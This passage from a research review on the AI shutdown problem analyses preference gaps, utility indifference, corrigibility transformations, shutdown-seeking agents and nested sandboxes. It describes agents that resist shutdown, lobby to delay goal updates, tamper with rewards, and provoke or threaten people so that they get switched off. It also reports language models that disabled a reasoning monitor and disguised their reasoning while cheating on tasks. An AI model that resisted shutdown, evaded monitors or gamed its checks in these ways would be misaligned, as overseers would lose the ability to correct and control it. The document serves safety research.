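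This reply deals with preferences between lengths. But the agent's choice also affects which cases it averages over within a length, so it violates Independence, one of the axioms from which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility theory. Independence requires an agent that prefers X to Y to also prefer a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z at the same odds, since Z is common to both gambles and shouldn't affect the choice.

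Thornley shows that neutral agents violate Independence with three lotteries:

- X gives ⟨1, shutdown⟩ with probability 0.8 and ⟨1, 5, shutdown⟩ with probability 0.2.
- Y gives ⟨1, shutdown⟩ with probability 0.2 and ⟨0, 5, shutdown⟩ with probability 0.8.
- Z gives ⟨1, 0, shutdown⟩ for certain.

| Lottery | Chance of a long run | Value if short | Average value if long |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.2 | 1 | 6 |
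| Y | 0.8 | 1 | 5 |
| Half X, half Z | 0.6 | 1 | 1.83 |
| Half Y, half Z | 0.9 | 1 | 2.78 |

The agent prefers X to Y, because X is just as good in the short run and better in the long run. Once each is mixed with Z, it prefers the mixture containing Y, because Z is a poor long run and makes up five-sixths of the long runs in the mixture with X but only five-ninths in the mixture with Y. An agent that maximised expected utility would prefer Y in both cases, since Y has an expected utility of 4.2 and X only 2.

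Neutrality+ also conflicts with Better Chances, the First Theorem's condition that an agent should want a higher chance of whatever it prefers. Suppose option P has a 0.9 chance of a short run worth $10 and a 0.1 chance of a long run worth nothing. Option Q has a 0.1 chance of a short run worth nothing and a 0.9 chance of a long run worth $9. Adding the average value of a short run to the average value of a long run gives $10 for P and $9 for Q, so the agent prefers P. But if it tosses a fair coin to choose between them, short runs are worth $9 on average and long runs $8.10, for a total of $17.10. The agent therefore prefers the coin toss to getting P for certain, even though the toss lowers its expected earnings from $9 to $8.55.

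This doesn't happen at the shutdown button in the First Theorem, where the agent has no preference between On and Off and therefore no preference between a higher and a lower chance of either.

Even the weakened version of Independence that Thornley uses to derive Neutrality+ is too strong for a neutral agent. Suppose the agent is indifferent between two lotteries that give each length the same probability. Thornley's condition says that it must remain indifferent when each of them is mixed in the same way with any third lottery. Recall the two even-chance gambles that set the common scale: Early pays only if the run is short, and Late only if it is long. The agent is indifferent between them when both pay $1, and also when both pay $2. Now mix the $2 versions half and half with a long run worth nothing:

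| Lottery | Value if short | Average value if long |
|---|---|---|
| Early, $1 | 1 | 0 |
| Late, $1 | 0 | 1 |
| Early, $2, mixed | 2 | 0 |
| Late, $2, mixed | 0 | 0.67 |

Neutrality implies that the agent prefers the mixed Early to the $1 Early, and the $1 Late to the mixed Late. Since the agent is indifferent between the two $1 gambles, Transitivity implies that it prefers the mixed Early to the mixed Late. This contradicts Thornley's condition, which requires it to be indifferent between the two mixed gambles.

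The derivation of Neutrality+ can be repaired with a weaker condition, because it only mixes in lotteries that share no length with the pair being compared, and this mixing creates no conflict. The First Theorem needs an even weaker condition, because its proof only swaps outcomes that are equally good at each length. The agent can satisfy both conditions.

### Money pumps and sticking to a plan

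A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with something worse than it could have kept by refusing to trade. Preference gaps make this possible. The ice-cream customer might swap mint with chips for pistachio and then pistachio for plain mint. The customer has no preference between the flavours in either swap, but ends up with one they like less than the one they started with. Petersen points out that the customer could have refused either swap. Petersen's rule of discarding any plan that the agent ranks below another prevents such losses without making the agent choose against its preferences.

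Thornley's answer is *resolute choice*, which means making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers argue that letting the past affect a preference between present options is irrational. Thornley replies that designers only need to build an agent that does this, rational or not. An agent whose options are all same-length lotteries will also rarely have a preference gap for anyone to exploit.

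The failure of Independence makes another money pump possible, one that doesn't need preference gaps. Suppose a coin toss gives the agent X on heads and Z on tails, and the agent can pay 10 cents to replace X with Y. Before the toss, it prefers the gamble with Y, so it pays. If the coin lands heads, it prefers X to Y and pays another 10 cents to swap back, leaving it 20 cents worse off than if it had never traded. If the coin lands tails, it is 10 cents worse off. An agent that looks ahead would foresee the second swap and refuse the first. But it would still want to commit to Y before the toss, and under Neutrality+ it would pay up to about 47 cents to do so.

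Resolute choice also prevents these losses, but it makes the agent less safe. Compared with X, Y yields one less unit of utility if the run is long and raises the chance of a long run from 0.2 to 0.8, so choosing Y amounts to resisting shutdown. After heads, a resolute agent that planned to take Y would take it, while a neutral agent without a plan would take X. Thornley argues elsewhere that neutral agents can carry out such plans only if they have some way to bind themselves, and that binding themselves will use up resources. An agent trained to be resolute can already bind itself without using any more resources.

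Petersen's rule is safer because it restricts only choices between options the agent doesn't rank. The agent can still take X after heads, so the rule doesn't block the money pump for Independence. Petersen's proofs for uncertain cases also assume that an agent values a gamble by the probability-weighted average of its outcomes, but Neutrality+ doesn't use this averaging.

### Could the agent change its own preferences?

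Some researchers expect agents to notice such losses and change their preferences in advance. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), by John Wentworth and David Lorell, treats an agent with gaps as a group of subagents with different preferences, and argues that the subagents will tend to make agreements that complete the group's preferences.

The earlier fact-finding agent with two scores shows how this could happen. The first score adds 20 for a long run and the second subtracts 20, and we can treat each score as a subagent that can veto any change of plan. Suppose the agent is equally likely to face either of two situations. In one, it finds 15 facts if it stays on and none if it shuts down. In the other, these outcomes are swapped. By default, the agent takes the option without facts in both situations. An agreement to always take the option with facts would change the first score by +35 in the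 first situation and −5 in the second, and the second score by −5 and +35. Both scores rise by 15 on average, so neither subagent vetoes the agreement. From then on, the agent decides whether to stay on by counting facts.

In the discussion of *What's hard about the shutdown problem*, Thornley replies that this tendency comes from a short-sighted veto rule and that agents could use other rules. But a neutral agent would want the same agreement even without vetoes. If it chooses at random in both situations, it expects 7.5 facts at each length. With the agreement it expects 15 at each length, so by Neutrality it prefers the agreement.

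Thornley accepts that money pumps for Independence could lead a neutral agent to make itself prefer Y to X, after which it would resist shutdown in such cases. Thornley expects self-modification to be difficult and resource-intensive, and thinks people could make it more so. A neutral agent would also use the available method that takes the fewest resources, which people would probably notice. But the need to spend resources deters self-modification less than it deters a single act of resistance, because the agent spends them once and its new preferences affect every later choice.

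Petersen considers a less deliberate way for gaps to disappear. An agent that remembers which options it has turned down will refuse anything it ranks below those options, which could gradually fix choices it used to make at random. Petersen proves that this never happens if no new options appear. If the agent discovers new options, some choices may become fixed, but at least one option from each group of comparable options remains open. For a preference-gap agent, each group contains the trajectories of one length, so the agent still chooses at random between the best short trajectory and the best long one. The proof covers only situations without chance events, so it doesn't rule out agreements like the one above.

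### Other impossibility results

Nayebi proves that no agent of a common type can be corrigible in every environment. These agents maximise the discounted sum of a single numerical reward. Nayebi considers environments with three features:

- a shutdown action, after which the reward is 0 forever;
- a tampering action, which fixes all later rewards at more than twice the highest normal reward;
- catastrophic states, which people want to avoid but which earn a positive reward.

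Nayebi's criteria are the three conditions of the shutdown problem and a fourth requiring the agent to build only successors that also accept shutdown. No single reward function makes an agent meet all four across these environments.

Preference gaps solve only part of this problem. Shutting down and carrying on produce trajectories of different lengths, so the zero reward after shutdown no longer gives the agent a reason to avoid shutting down. But if a preference-gap agent ranked same-length trajectories by this reward, it would still tamper, because tampering earns more reward at nearly every length, and it would still have a reason to enter catastrophic states.

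Nayebi's solution, which ranks five scores in order of importance, keeps Completeness. In the one-round game, the assistant adds its weighted scores into one number, so it can compare any two histories. The assistant avoids the problem because its safety scores depend on whether it defers to the human and keeps the switch working. The only condition of the First Theorem it gives up is Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.

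Thorstad discusses another result, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, about agents that meet a new situation after training. Any reward function that favours shutdown there can be changed by swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. A patient enough agent with the new function will avoid shutdown. If training makes every reward function that fits the training data equally likely, shutdown becomes less likely as the number of such states grows. Thorstad rejects the assumption that these functions are equally likely, since someone who has learned not to steal goats is also unlikely to steal an albino snake. A preference-gap agent violates a different premise, that a single reward ranks shutdown against everything else. But if training left behaviour in new situations so uncertain, developers couldn't rely on the agent to satisfy POST there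 either.

Benavoli and colleagues also give up Completeness, but for human preferences about tasks, so that the robot doesn't mistake people's indecision for error. The robot has no preference gap between being on and being off. In their own version of the shutdown theorems, they reject the premise that the value of being on or off doesn't depend on the command.

They also reject the Archimedean axiom, which rules out one thing being infinitely more important than another. Suppose a robot can obey and do its task well, obey and do it badly, or disobey. The axiom implies that it should accept some small enough chance of disobeying in order to do the task well instead of badly. A robot that puts obedience first won't accept even a one-in-a-billion chance. Since two plans will rarely carry exactly the same chance of disobedience, such a robot might almost never consider its task when choosing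 between them. A preference-gap agent can keep the axiom, which Thornley assumes within each length, and can weigh risks against results there. But POST doesn't make it put a shutdown command ahead of its task.

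## Utility indifference as another way out

A fixed reward for shutting down stops matching the value of staying on whenever the agent's prospects change. Utility indifference recalculates the reward each time to keep the two equal. An agent built this way still maximises expected utility and has no preference gaps, so it satisfies Completeness. It escapes the Second Theorem because it violates Option Set Independence.

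*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) introduced the idea with an AI wired to explosives, which someone is ready to detonate at the first sign of defection. An AI that would lose utility by being blown up has a reason to seize the detonator before it defects. Armstrong removes that reason by making the AI's expected utility the same whether or not the explosives go off. He adjusts the utility of every outcome in which they go off, subtracting the utility the AI would expect from an explosion and adding what it would expect without one. If the AI ever defects, it will probably leave the detonator alone, because seizing it would only complicate the plan, and people can then destroy it. People need access to the AI's utility function to make this adjustment, but they don't have to understand it.

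Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, addressed the related problem of agents that learn new values and may try to manipulate the learning. That year, Soares and colleagues, including Armstrong, applied a version of utility indifference to the shutdown button.

### The correcting term

Let *a*₁ be the action that the agent takes in their model before anybody can press the button. The programmers supply two utility functions: *U*ₙ for the agent's normal task, and *U*ₛ, which rewards shutting down. The agent maximises a combination of the two:

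- *U* = *U*ₙ if nobody presses the button
- *U* = *U*ₛ + *f*(*a*₁) if somebody does

The correcting term *f* depends on the agent's first action:

*f*(*a*₁) = E[*U*ₙ | no press; *a*₁] − E[*U*ₛ | press; *a*₁].

E[*U*ₙ | no press; *a*₁] is the normal utility that the agent expects if it takes *a*₁ and nobody presses the button. Adding it compensates the agent for what it loses by shutting down, so the agent has no reason to prevent a press. Subtracting the second expectation cancels the utility that the agent expects from shutting down, so it has no reason to cause a press.

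Suppose the fact-finding agent expects to find 10 facts if nobody presses the button, and the effort of manipulating people would reduce the number it finds by one. Let *U*ₛ be 1 if the agent shuts down after a press and 0 if it refuses.

| Action | Chance of a press | Utility without a press | Correcting term | Utility with a press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 0.5 | 10 | 9 | 1 + 9 = 10 | 10 |
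| Prevent | 0.1 | 9 | 8 | 1 + 8 = 9 | 9 |
| Cause | 0.9 | 9 | 8 | 1 + 8 = 9 | 9 |

In each row the agent gets the same utility with or without a press, so the chance of a press doesn't affect the total. Manipulation would only lose the agent a fact, so it chooses Leave. If its prospects improve to 15 facts, the correcting term for Leave rises to 14. Leave is then worth 15 and the other two actions are worth 14 each, so it still chooses Leave. With a fixed reward of 10 for shutting down, the same improvement led the agent to prevent a press. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent never gives up any normal utility to change the probability of a press.

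The agent also shuts down when somebody presses the button. By then its first action has fixed the correcting term, which adds 9 to both shutting down and refusing, so shutting down scores 10 and refusing scores 9.

The compensation has to match what the agent would get by avoiding shutdown. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a naive version that sets the compensation to whatever the agent would expect to get once it has reached a state where people can shut it down. An agent with better prospects elsewhere may still avoid such states, or turn itself into an agent without a shutdown button.

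### A tie that moves with the options

By the Second Theorem, an agent that is indifferent between shutting down and finding 10 facts must prefer finding 15 facts to shutting down. Yet the agent above is indifferent to a press when it expects 10 facts and also when it expects 15. This is possible because shutting down has no fixed place in its ranking:

| Best run available if nobody presses | Utility of shutting down | Utility of a 10-fact run | Utility of a 15-fact run |
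|---|---|---|---|
| 10 facts | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| 15 facts | 15 | 10 | 15 |

Within each row, every outcome has a number, so the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. The theorem's conclusion also holds within each row. In the top row, the agent ranks a 15-fact run above shutting down but cannot get one. When such a run becomes available, the correcting term rises and the bottom row applies. The new option then turns a tie between shutting down and the 10-fact run into a preference for shutting down. Option Set Independence forbids this kind of change, and Thornley identifies it as the condition such agents violate.

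Utility indifference uses a correcting term to keep an agent exactly indifferent between shutting down and continuing to run. Thornley calls this tie a knife edge, and the term maintains it only by changing whenever the agent's expectations change. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, add that designers must calculate such corrections from the agent's own beliefs, even where those beliefs are wrong. An agent with a preference gap has no preference between shutting down and any available run. No improvement to a run changes that, so nothing has to be recalculated when the agent's prospects change.

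Suppose the agent learns of a better source and now expects 15 facts, but the correction still uses the old forecast of 10. Leave is then worth 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 10 = 12.5. Prevent is worth 0.9 × 14 + 0.1 × 9 = 13.5, so the agent chooses Prevent.

Indifference is in one respect easier to rely on than a preference gap. An expected utility maximiser already won't give anything up for a change that gains it nothing, whereas a preference gap doesn't guarantee this, as the example of the agent with two scores showed.

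### Planning as if nobody will press the button

The expected utility of each first action is E[*U*ₙ | no press; *a*₁]. An agent that cared only about its normal task and was certain that nobody would press the button would calculate the same number. Soares and colleagues conclude that their agent behaves just like that one until it sees whether somebody has pressed the button.

A utility-indifferent agent can act as if an event won't happen without falsely believing that it won't. Armstrong and O'Rourke explain this with a coin. An agent certain that the coin will land tails will bet on tails at any odds. So will an agent without that certainty that gets a fixed reward whenever the coin lands heads, because the bet affects its reward only if the coin lands tails. They prove that the two agents behave alike for any event that neither can influence, and call the effect "effective disbelief".

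Utility indifference can lead an agent to plan poorly. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 99% chance that somebody will shut it down tonight. It can earn $2 today, or invest and earn $3 tomorrow if it is still running. An ordinary maximiser of expected dollars values the investment at 3 cents, so it takes the $2. The utility-indifferent agent values the investment at the full $3 and invests, although it will almost certainly be shut down before it can collect.

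A preference-gap agent also ignores the 99%, but it still considers the case in which it shuts down. If a dollar counts equally in the short and long runs, then under Neutrality+ taking the money is worth 2 in each, for a total of 4. Investing is worth 0 in the short run and 3 in the long one, for a total of 3, so the agent takes the $2. It ignores its influence over shutdown but can still prepare for it, unlike an agent that acts as if shutdown won't happen. Soares and colleagues trace two further faults to the correcting term. Their agent won't give up anything to keep its shutdown mechanism working, and it can gain by arranging for its shutdown button to be pressed after bad news.

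### Wristbands and petrol cars

Later work extended the method from shutdown to changes of goal. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at the door of a concert and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. The robot loses a point if it asks a guest for identification, or if an occasional human check finds a mistake. It gains a point for each drink it serves to a guest with a wristband. If it simply maximizes its total points, it gives everybody a wristband so that it can serve more drinks, and averages 0.99 points per guest. It would average about 0.50 if it gave wristbands only to guests who look like adults.

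The remedy is to switch the robot from door points to drink points when it moves to the bar, and to correct its score once at the switch. The correction adds the points the robot would have expected under the old goal and subtracts the points it expects under the new one. Handing out extra wristbands then gains the robot nothing, so at the door it gives them only to guests who look like adults.

Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated an agent that runs a car factory. At first each petrol car is worth 2 points and each electric car 1. After six timesteps the people decide against petrol cars and press a button that changes the value of a petrol car to −2. The agent can give up one car in ten to lobby for the button to be pressed later or earlier. Without a correcting term it lobbies for delay, and with enough influence it delays the button press for the whole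 life of the factory.

Holtman first tried to stop the lobbying by raising the value of electric cars after the button press. The agent lobbied to delay the press at 1.5 points per car and to hasten it at 2.5, and it stopped lobbying only at 2. Designers would have to choose this number before starting the agent, since the agent could lobby over a later choice. When Holtman instead used a correcting term that the agent calculates at the moment of the press, the agent never lobbied, however much influence it had.

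Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, replaced the button with a terminal through which people can upload a new reward function at any time. The simulations show the agent planning as if nobody will ever use the terminal. In one of them, the agent can stop production for a timestep to build equipment that raises output from 10 to 16 petrol cars per timestep. When it gets this chance just before the people turn against petrol cars, it builds the equipment and never uses it, although it can predict exactly when the change will come. Holtman calls this "bureaucratic blindness" and compares it to an agency that keeps approving subsidies under the old rules until the day the new ones take effect. Such an agency also spends nothing on lobbying against the new rules.

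The lobbying can return in a more complicated simulation. If people there still see petrol cars coming out of the factory three timesteps after the change, they conclude that something has broken and wreck the petrol equipment. The corrected agent obeys the change, so the attack never happens. But its compensation equals what an agent that ignored the change would have earned, and such an agent would want to delay the change to delay the attack. The corrected agent therefore lobbies when each act of lobbying delays the change by between 0.4 and 0.8 of a timestep. It stops once each act can delay the change by a full timestep. Holtman finds it encouraging that the more powerful agents behave better, but doubts that designers can remove the incentive in every real case.

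*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) treats indifference as the result of editing the world model the agent plans with. Designers can always make an agent indifferent to an event by deleting enough of the model. Deleting every reward, for example, makes the agent indifferent to everything but also useless, so the difficulty is deleting no more than necessary.

### Refusing updates for free

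These methods require that designers can write down, or at least edit, the agent's utility function. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, offers a method that fits more easily with training. Its first step is to give the agent a way to refuse any update to its goal, including shutdown, without penalty. An agent that can refuse this way has no reason to use resources to block updates by other means.

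The next step changes the goal so that the agent accepts updates anyway. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*, refuse) be the total future reward that the agent predicts under its original goal if it takes action *a* in state *s* and refuses any update. Under the new goal, its reward for the action is

- *Q*(*s*, *a*, refuse) if it refuses updates
- *Q*(*s*, *a*, refuse) + *δ* if it accepts them,

where *δ* is a positive bonus. The agent is rewarded as though it had refused, whatever it does, and gets a little extra for accepting.

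In Hudson's main example, the agent has to cross a tile to reach its target, and the tile may set off a shutdown request. The agent can first detour to push a button that disables these requests. Suppose the target is worth 10, the detour costs 1, the tile sets off a request 90% of the time, and *δ* is 0.5.

| Action | Original goal | New goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path, refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Direct path, accept | 1 | 10.5 |
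| Detour, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Detour, accept | 9 | 9.5 |

If the agent could not refuse shutdown, its original goal would favour the detour, by 9 to 1. If it can refuse freely, that goal favours the direct path, by 10 to 9. The new goal still ranks the direct path first but makes accepting shutdown better than refusing on either path, so the agent goes straight to the target and shuts down if asked.

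The agent gets the bonus for being willing to accept a request, whether or not one arrives, so it gains nothing by provoking or avoiding requests. Designers therefore don't have to balance the size of the bonus as they would a fixed reward for shutting down, and a bonus of 100 would lead to the same choice.

The new goal is also completely short-sighted, because the agent counts only its reward for the present action. The agent can still be useful, despite Thornley's argument that an agent without any patience would be useless, because each reward already contains a forecast of the whole future under the original goal. The agent receives the reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so it can't raise the reward by tampering with its goal in the meantime.

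Hudson proves that the transformation makes any goal corrigible unless the goal values its own preservation. "Corrigible" here has a narrower meaning than it does for Soares and colleagues, namely that guaranteeing the goal would survive every properly sent update would not change which actions are best. Until an update arrives, the agent also achieves its original goal as well as an agent that still had that goal, provided the rest of the world treats the two alike. But its forecasts assume that it refuses every update, so it should have the same problem as the car factory, investing in equipment for a goal that people are about to replace.

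### Tests in small worlds and on language models

Hudson trained small neural networks on a version of the tile problem with two shutdown tiles. People had approved only one as a channel for shutdown requests, and each tile had a button that disabled it. The agent was supposed to disable the unapproved tile and obey the approved one, which sent a request 90% of the time. Over 64 training runs, agents with the transformed goal accepted shutdown in 89% of tests when both tiles were active and in 92% when only the approved tile was active. Agents with ordinary training, or with an added reward for shutting down, accepted in fewer than 10% of tests. Agents that had no way to refuse learned to disable the approved tile instead, in 62.5% and 80% of tests.

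In a second experiment, agents earned reward for picking any fruit, but picking certain unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update to their goal that would make them pick only ripe fruit. The transformed agents accepted the update in 95% to 98% of cases, depending on how much fruit there was, while ordinary agents accepted it in about 5%. A large reward for updating worked nearly as well where fruit was plentiful, with 96% acceptance, but acceptance was only 74% where fruit was scarce. Agents that couldn't refuse the update mostly avoided the supervised fruit.

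For language models, Hudson described the transformed goal in a prompt. Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo each received 64 coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, along with instructions to cheat. A second model monitored their reasoning, and Hudson warned them in the prompt that nobody would run their code if the monitor caught them. When the models could switch the monitor off, they did so in 73% of tasks on average, with a low of 33% for GPT-OSS-120B and a high of 100% for GLM-5-Turbo. With the transformed goal, they switched it off in an average of 1% of tasks. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%, while they cheated about as often as before.

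The prompt for the transformed goal told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor "but without actually disabling" it, so they may simply have been following that instruction. Hudson did not test a prompt that kept the ordinary goal and added a plain ban on disabling the monitor, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The small networks are better evidence for the mechanism because they learned from rewards alone, though in very simple worlds. Hudson expects language models to learn the goal more robustly through training than from a prompt, but has not yet tested this.

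### When blocking the button is free

If the button in the tile example lay on the direct path, the agent could push it without losing any time. Reaching the target would then be worth 10.5 whether or not the agent pushed the button, so it might well push it. Hudson acknowledges that the transformation doesn't discourage prevention that leaves the agent no worse off, and advises people to set up their update channels so that any disruption leaves the agent at least slightly worse off.

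The correcting term has the same weakness. In a further test at the car factory, Holtman let the agent press the button itself or disable it. If either action lowered output by 1% for a timestep, the agent did neither. If they left output unchanged, the agent was indifferent between pressing the button, disabling it and leaving it alone. If they raised output by 1%, it always pressed the button or disabled it. ReSIC fails in the same cases, so a preference-gap agent is no safer in those cases.

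Holtman suggests a design in which interfering with the button takes a lot of resources. People keep sending the agent messages, signed with a secret key, that permit it to continue with its present goal, and the agent treats silence as a press of the button. To disable this button, the agent would have to break the encryption or steal the key, using resources it could otherwise put into building cars.

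## Giving an agent the goal of being shut down

Designers use utility indifference and preference gaps to stop an agent from caring about its shutdown button. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, the philosophers Goldstein and Robinson (2024) instead propose an agent whose only final goal is to be shut down. Such an agent would press an unguarded button at once, so its developers put barriers in the way and remove them in return for work. Goldstein and Robinson call this setup an unfriendly environment.

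Developers who worry that the agent will learn to hack can lock the shutdown button in a safe that opens with a cryptographic code, and promise to open it once the agent has finished its tasks. An agent that can't break the code has to do the tasks to reach the button, while one that can will open the safe and shut itself down instead of using its new skill on anything else. If developers worry about internet access, they can post the shutdown instructions on a website. If they worry about disobedience, they can order the agent not to shut down, so that it has to learn to disobey before it can reach its goal.

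### A reward scale that makes shutdown the best outcome

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) had already shown, in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, that a small change can give an agent this goal. They studied idealised learners such as AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment but that no real computer could run. The probabilities these agents assign to their possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies, meaning that it observes nothing more and takes no more actions. If the observations that could follow an action have a total probability of 0.7, the agent acts as though the action has a 0.3 chance of killing it. Death is worth 0 because a dead agent collects no more reward.

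Death is worth 0, and whether that is good or bad depends on the other rewards. If working well earns 0.9 and working badly earns 0.2, an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death, because every alternative is better. If we subtract 1 from both rewards, they become −0.1 and −0.8, but death is still worth 0, so the agent chooses death whenever it can. In ordinary reinforcement learning, subtracting 1 from every reward would not change the agent's behavior, because the reward after death would fall too.

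Martin and colleagues suggest using this as a tripwire. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was competent enough, instead of improving itself towards superintelligence. They warn that such an agent would itself be a safety risk, and that giving it a fairly safe way to self-destruct is a hard design problem.

Another of their results is a problem for an agent that works in the hope of being shut down. A learner never observes its own death, so each risk it survives makes it more confident that what it has been doing is safe. If people offered such an agent a small chance of shutdown for each task, every task it survived would be evidence that work doesn't lead to shutdown, though it could still believe that some other action would.

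### The case for the goal

Goldstein and Robinson argue that shutdown is much easier to specify than a goal like human flourishing. Developers could define shutdown as the agent's use of computing power falling below some level. They could train the agent by putting a shutdown button in its training environment and giving it a large reward for each press. The goal also doesn't depend on the task, so the same training would work for an agent that runs a business and one that writes code.

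Training could still produce the wrong goal. An agent might come to value pressing the button for its own sake, and disconnect the button so that it could keep pressing it. Goldstein and Robinson mention Martin and colleagues' negative rewards as a possible remedy. They also accept that an agent may learn a goal other than the one its developers reward. It might learn to press the kind of button it met in training but not to seek shutdown in other settings.

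Goldstein and Robinson next consider what an agent does after reaching its goal. Suppose an agent wants to make at least a thousand paperclips and has made a million. It is 99.999% sure that it has succeeded, but it can always become a little surer by making spares or checking its count, and it may use up more and more resources this way. They call this *entrenchment*. An agent that has shut down can't entrench. If shutting down means ceasing to exist, an agent also can't wrongly believe that it has shut down, because it must exist to believe anything. Any entrenchment must therefore come before the agent shuts down. The argument is weaker for an agent that wants only a temporary shutdown, since it might first set up defences to stop people from disabling it permanently while it is off.

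The goal also works as a tripwire. If an agent develops a dangerous ability after its release, it uses that ability to shut itself down, even if nobody is monitoring it. Goldstein and Robinson argue that the goal gives an agent little extra incentive to develop such abilities, because these abilities are useful for most other goals too. They concede that the tripwire doesn't help with a dangerous agent that pretends to be safe until its release, or with one that later loses its shutdown goal.

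### How much the agent will pay

A shutdown-seeking agent can satisfy every condition of the First Theorem and have complete preferences. It prefers its button to be pressed, so by the second half of the theorem it tries to cause a press. Thornley's statement of the shutdown problem requires that an agent not do this, so Goldstein and Robinson's design meets only some of the requirements for a solution.

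In exchange, developers don't have to set the reward precisely. With a fixed reward for shutting down, Soares and colleagues had to keep the reward between two thresholds that moved with the agent's prospects. Here, developers set the reward so far above the upper threshold that ordinary changes in those prospects don't bring the threshold up to it. But a higher reward also makes the agent willing to sacrifice more to get it.

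Suppose an agent makes paperclips and values an early shutdown as much as 20 extra paperclips. If it leaves its shutdown button alone, somebody will press it with probability 0.1. The agent can raise this probability to 0.9 by provoking people, but it then makes one fewer paperclip whether or not they press the button. The last row shows how a preference-gap agent would score the same options under Neutrality+, if a paperclip counts equally in short and long runs.

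| | Leave | Provoke |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips if somebody presses the button | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if nobody does | 3 | 2 |
| Expected paperclips | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| Expected utility for the shutdown-seeking agent | 4.8 | 18.2 |
| Sum for the preference-gap agent | 4 | 2 |

The shutdown-seeking agent provokes people, and it would do so even if it had to give up many more paperclips. A press is worth 1 + 20 = 21 to it and no press is worth 3, so raising the probability of a press by 0.8 is worth 0.8 × (21 − 3) = 14.4 paperclips. That is more than the agent can make, so it would even destroy existing paperclips if this got its button pressed.

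In Goldstein and Robinson's main version, shutdown is the agent's only goal, so the agent would give up any number of paperclips to raise the probability of shutdown from 0.10 to 0.11. Taking away its paperclips therefore won't discourage it from provoking people. The only way to discourage it is to make provocation less likely than work to lead to shutdown.

### Misbehaving in order to be switched off

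This is difficult because the button exists to stop agents that behave badly. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent that can't press its own button might cause harm intentionally to convince its programmers to press it. If finishing its work gets the agent shut down 95% of the time and threatening people does so 99% of the time, it will threaten people.

Goldstein and Robinson recognise that an agent with the goal of being shut down might be harmful, or useless because people have to keep switching it off. Their main reply is that the design fails safely. Suppose the agent's job is to draw cute animals, and it starts drawing disturbing ones to get itself shut down. People switch it off, change its environment so that misbehaving is no longer a good way to get shut down, and try again. One change they suggest is a *slow shutdown*, in which people respond to bad behaviour by cutting the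 agent's computing power until it is almost off, leaving it unable to manipulate anyone or speed up its own shutdown.

A slow shutdown would stop the harm without giving the agent what it wants, but it deters only an agent that minds waiting or doubts that people will ever finish shutting it down. A patient agent that expects them to finish loses nothing by misbehaving.

The reply about safe failure depends on how much damage the agent does before people give in and shut it down. Disturbing pictures do little damage, but the more reluctant people are to lose the agent, the more harm it must do to persuade them to press the button. A company that gets most of its income from its agent might ignore a lot of bad behaviour. If people press the button at the first sign of trouble, the harm is small, but the agent has a quick way to avoid its work.

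Goldstein and Robinson say that manipulation would be a decisive objection only if nobody could design an environment that prevents it. They doubt that anyone can easily show that such an environment is impossible, though they accept that it may be for superintelligent agents. Their standard is too low for a safety measure, since a design can be dangerous even if some possible environment would prevent manipulation. They also suggest using shutdown-seeking agents only during development, to test the process for building AI, and then releasing agents with other goals. Users would not have to deal with agents trying to get themselves switched off, but the released agents would lack the tripwire.

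### Shutting down by the wrong means and staying off

An agent that wants to be shut down may not care what else it destroys in the process. Goldstein and Robinson imagine one that uses a bomb to destroy itself and kills a large part of the population. If the agent regards all its copies, and all similar systems, as itself, it might try to destroy the whole world to be sure that none of them is still running. Goldstein and Robinson say it will be important to keep agents from thinking of themselves this way, but don't explain how. Developers might find it hard to settle what counts as the same agent when a language model runs as many short-lived copies.

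The agent may also worry that its attempt to shut down will fail and that people will then stop it from trying again, which could give it a reason to take power from them first. Goldstein and Robinson reply that people might notice and block an attempt to take power, so the agent does better by trying to shut down. People who noticed the attempt could also let the agent shut down at once. This reply works well for an agent that people can still stop, but less well for one that is sure of winning. Such an agent could probably switch itself off whenever it liked, but if it wants to stay off, it also has to consider whether people will restart it.

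An agent with the goal of being shut down might build helpers to keep it off. Goldstein and Robinson argue that an agent would want the helpers it builds for its work to be safe. The agent doesn't know how to give a new AI exactly the goal it wants, so it has the same reason people do to give the helper the goal of shutdown. But this argument doesn't apply to a helper that guards the agent's off-switch after the agent has shut down. A helper that wanted to shut down would guard the switch poorly, so the agent has a reason to give it some other goal.

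### Two sandboxes and an easy button

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) tries to avoid these outcomes by making the harmless way of shutting down by far the easiest. The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes, computing environments that restrict what a program can reach. Developers make the inner sandbox just strong enough that they would start to worry if an AI broke out of it. They put a simple, fast and reliable shutdown button between the two sandboxes, and make the outer one as hard and slow to escape as they can. The AI communicates with people through a restricted channel, such as text messages. Its primary goal is to shut itself down with the button. If it can't, its secondary goal is to be helpful.

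For this to work, every dangerous ability must give the AI a quick way out of the inner sandbox. Developers could, for example, set up a public website that opens the inner sandbox when anyone visits it, and tell the AI the address. An AI that gains access to the web, or can talk somebody into visiting the site, can reach the button. To catch an AI that is good at manipulation, developers could add puzzles about what other people are thinking. The puzzles must be easier to solve than real people are to manipulate, or the AI may start manipulating people while it is still locked in.

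Conitzer's design doesn't depend on people noticing the danger. Leaving the shutdown decision to people works only if they can tell when an AI should be shut down and are willing to give up its benefits.

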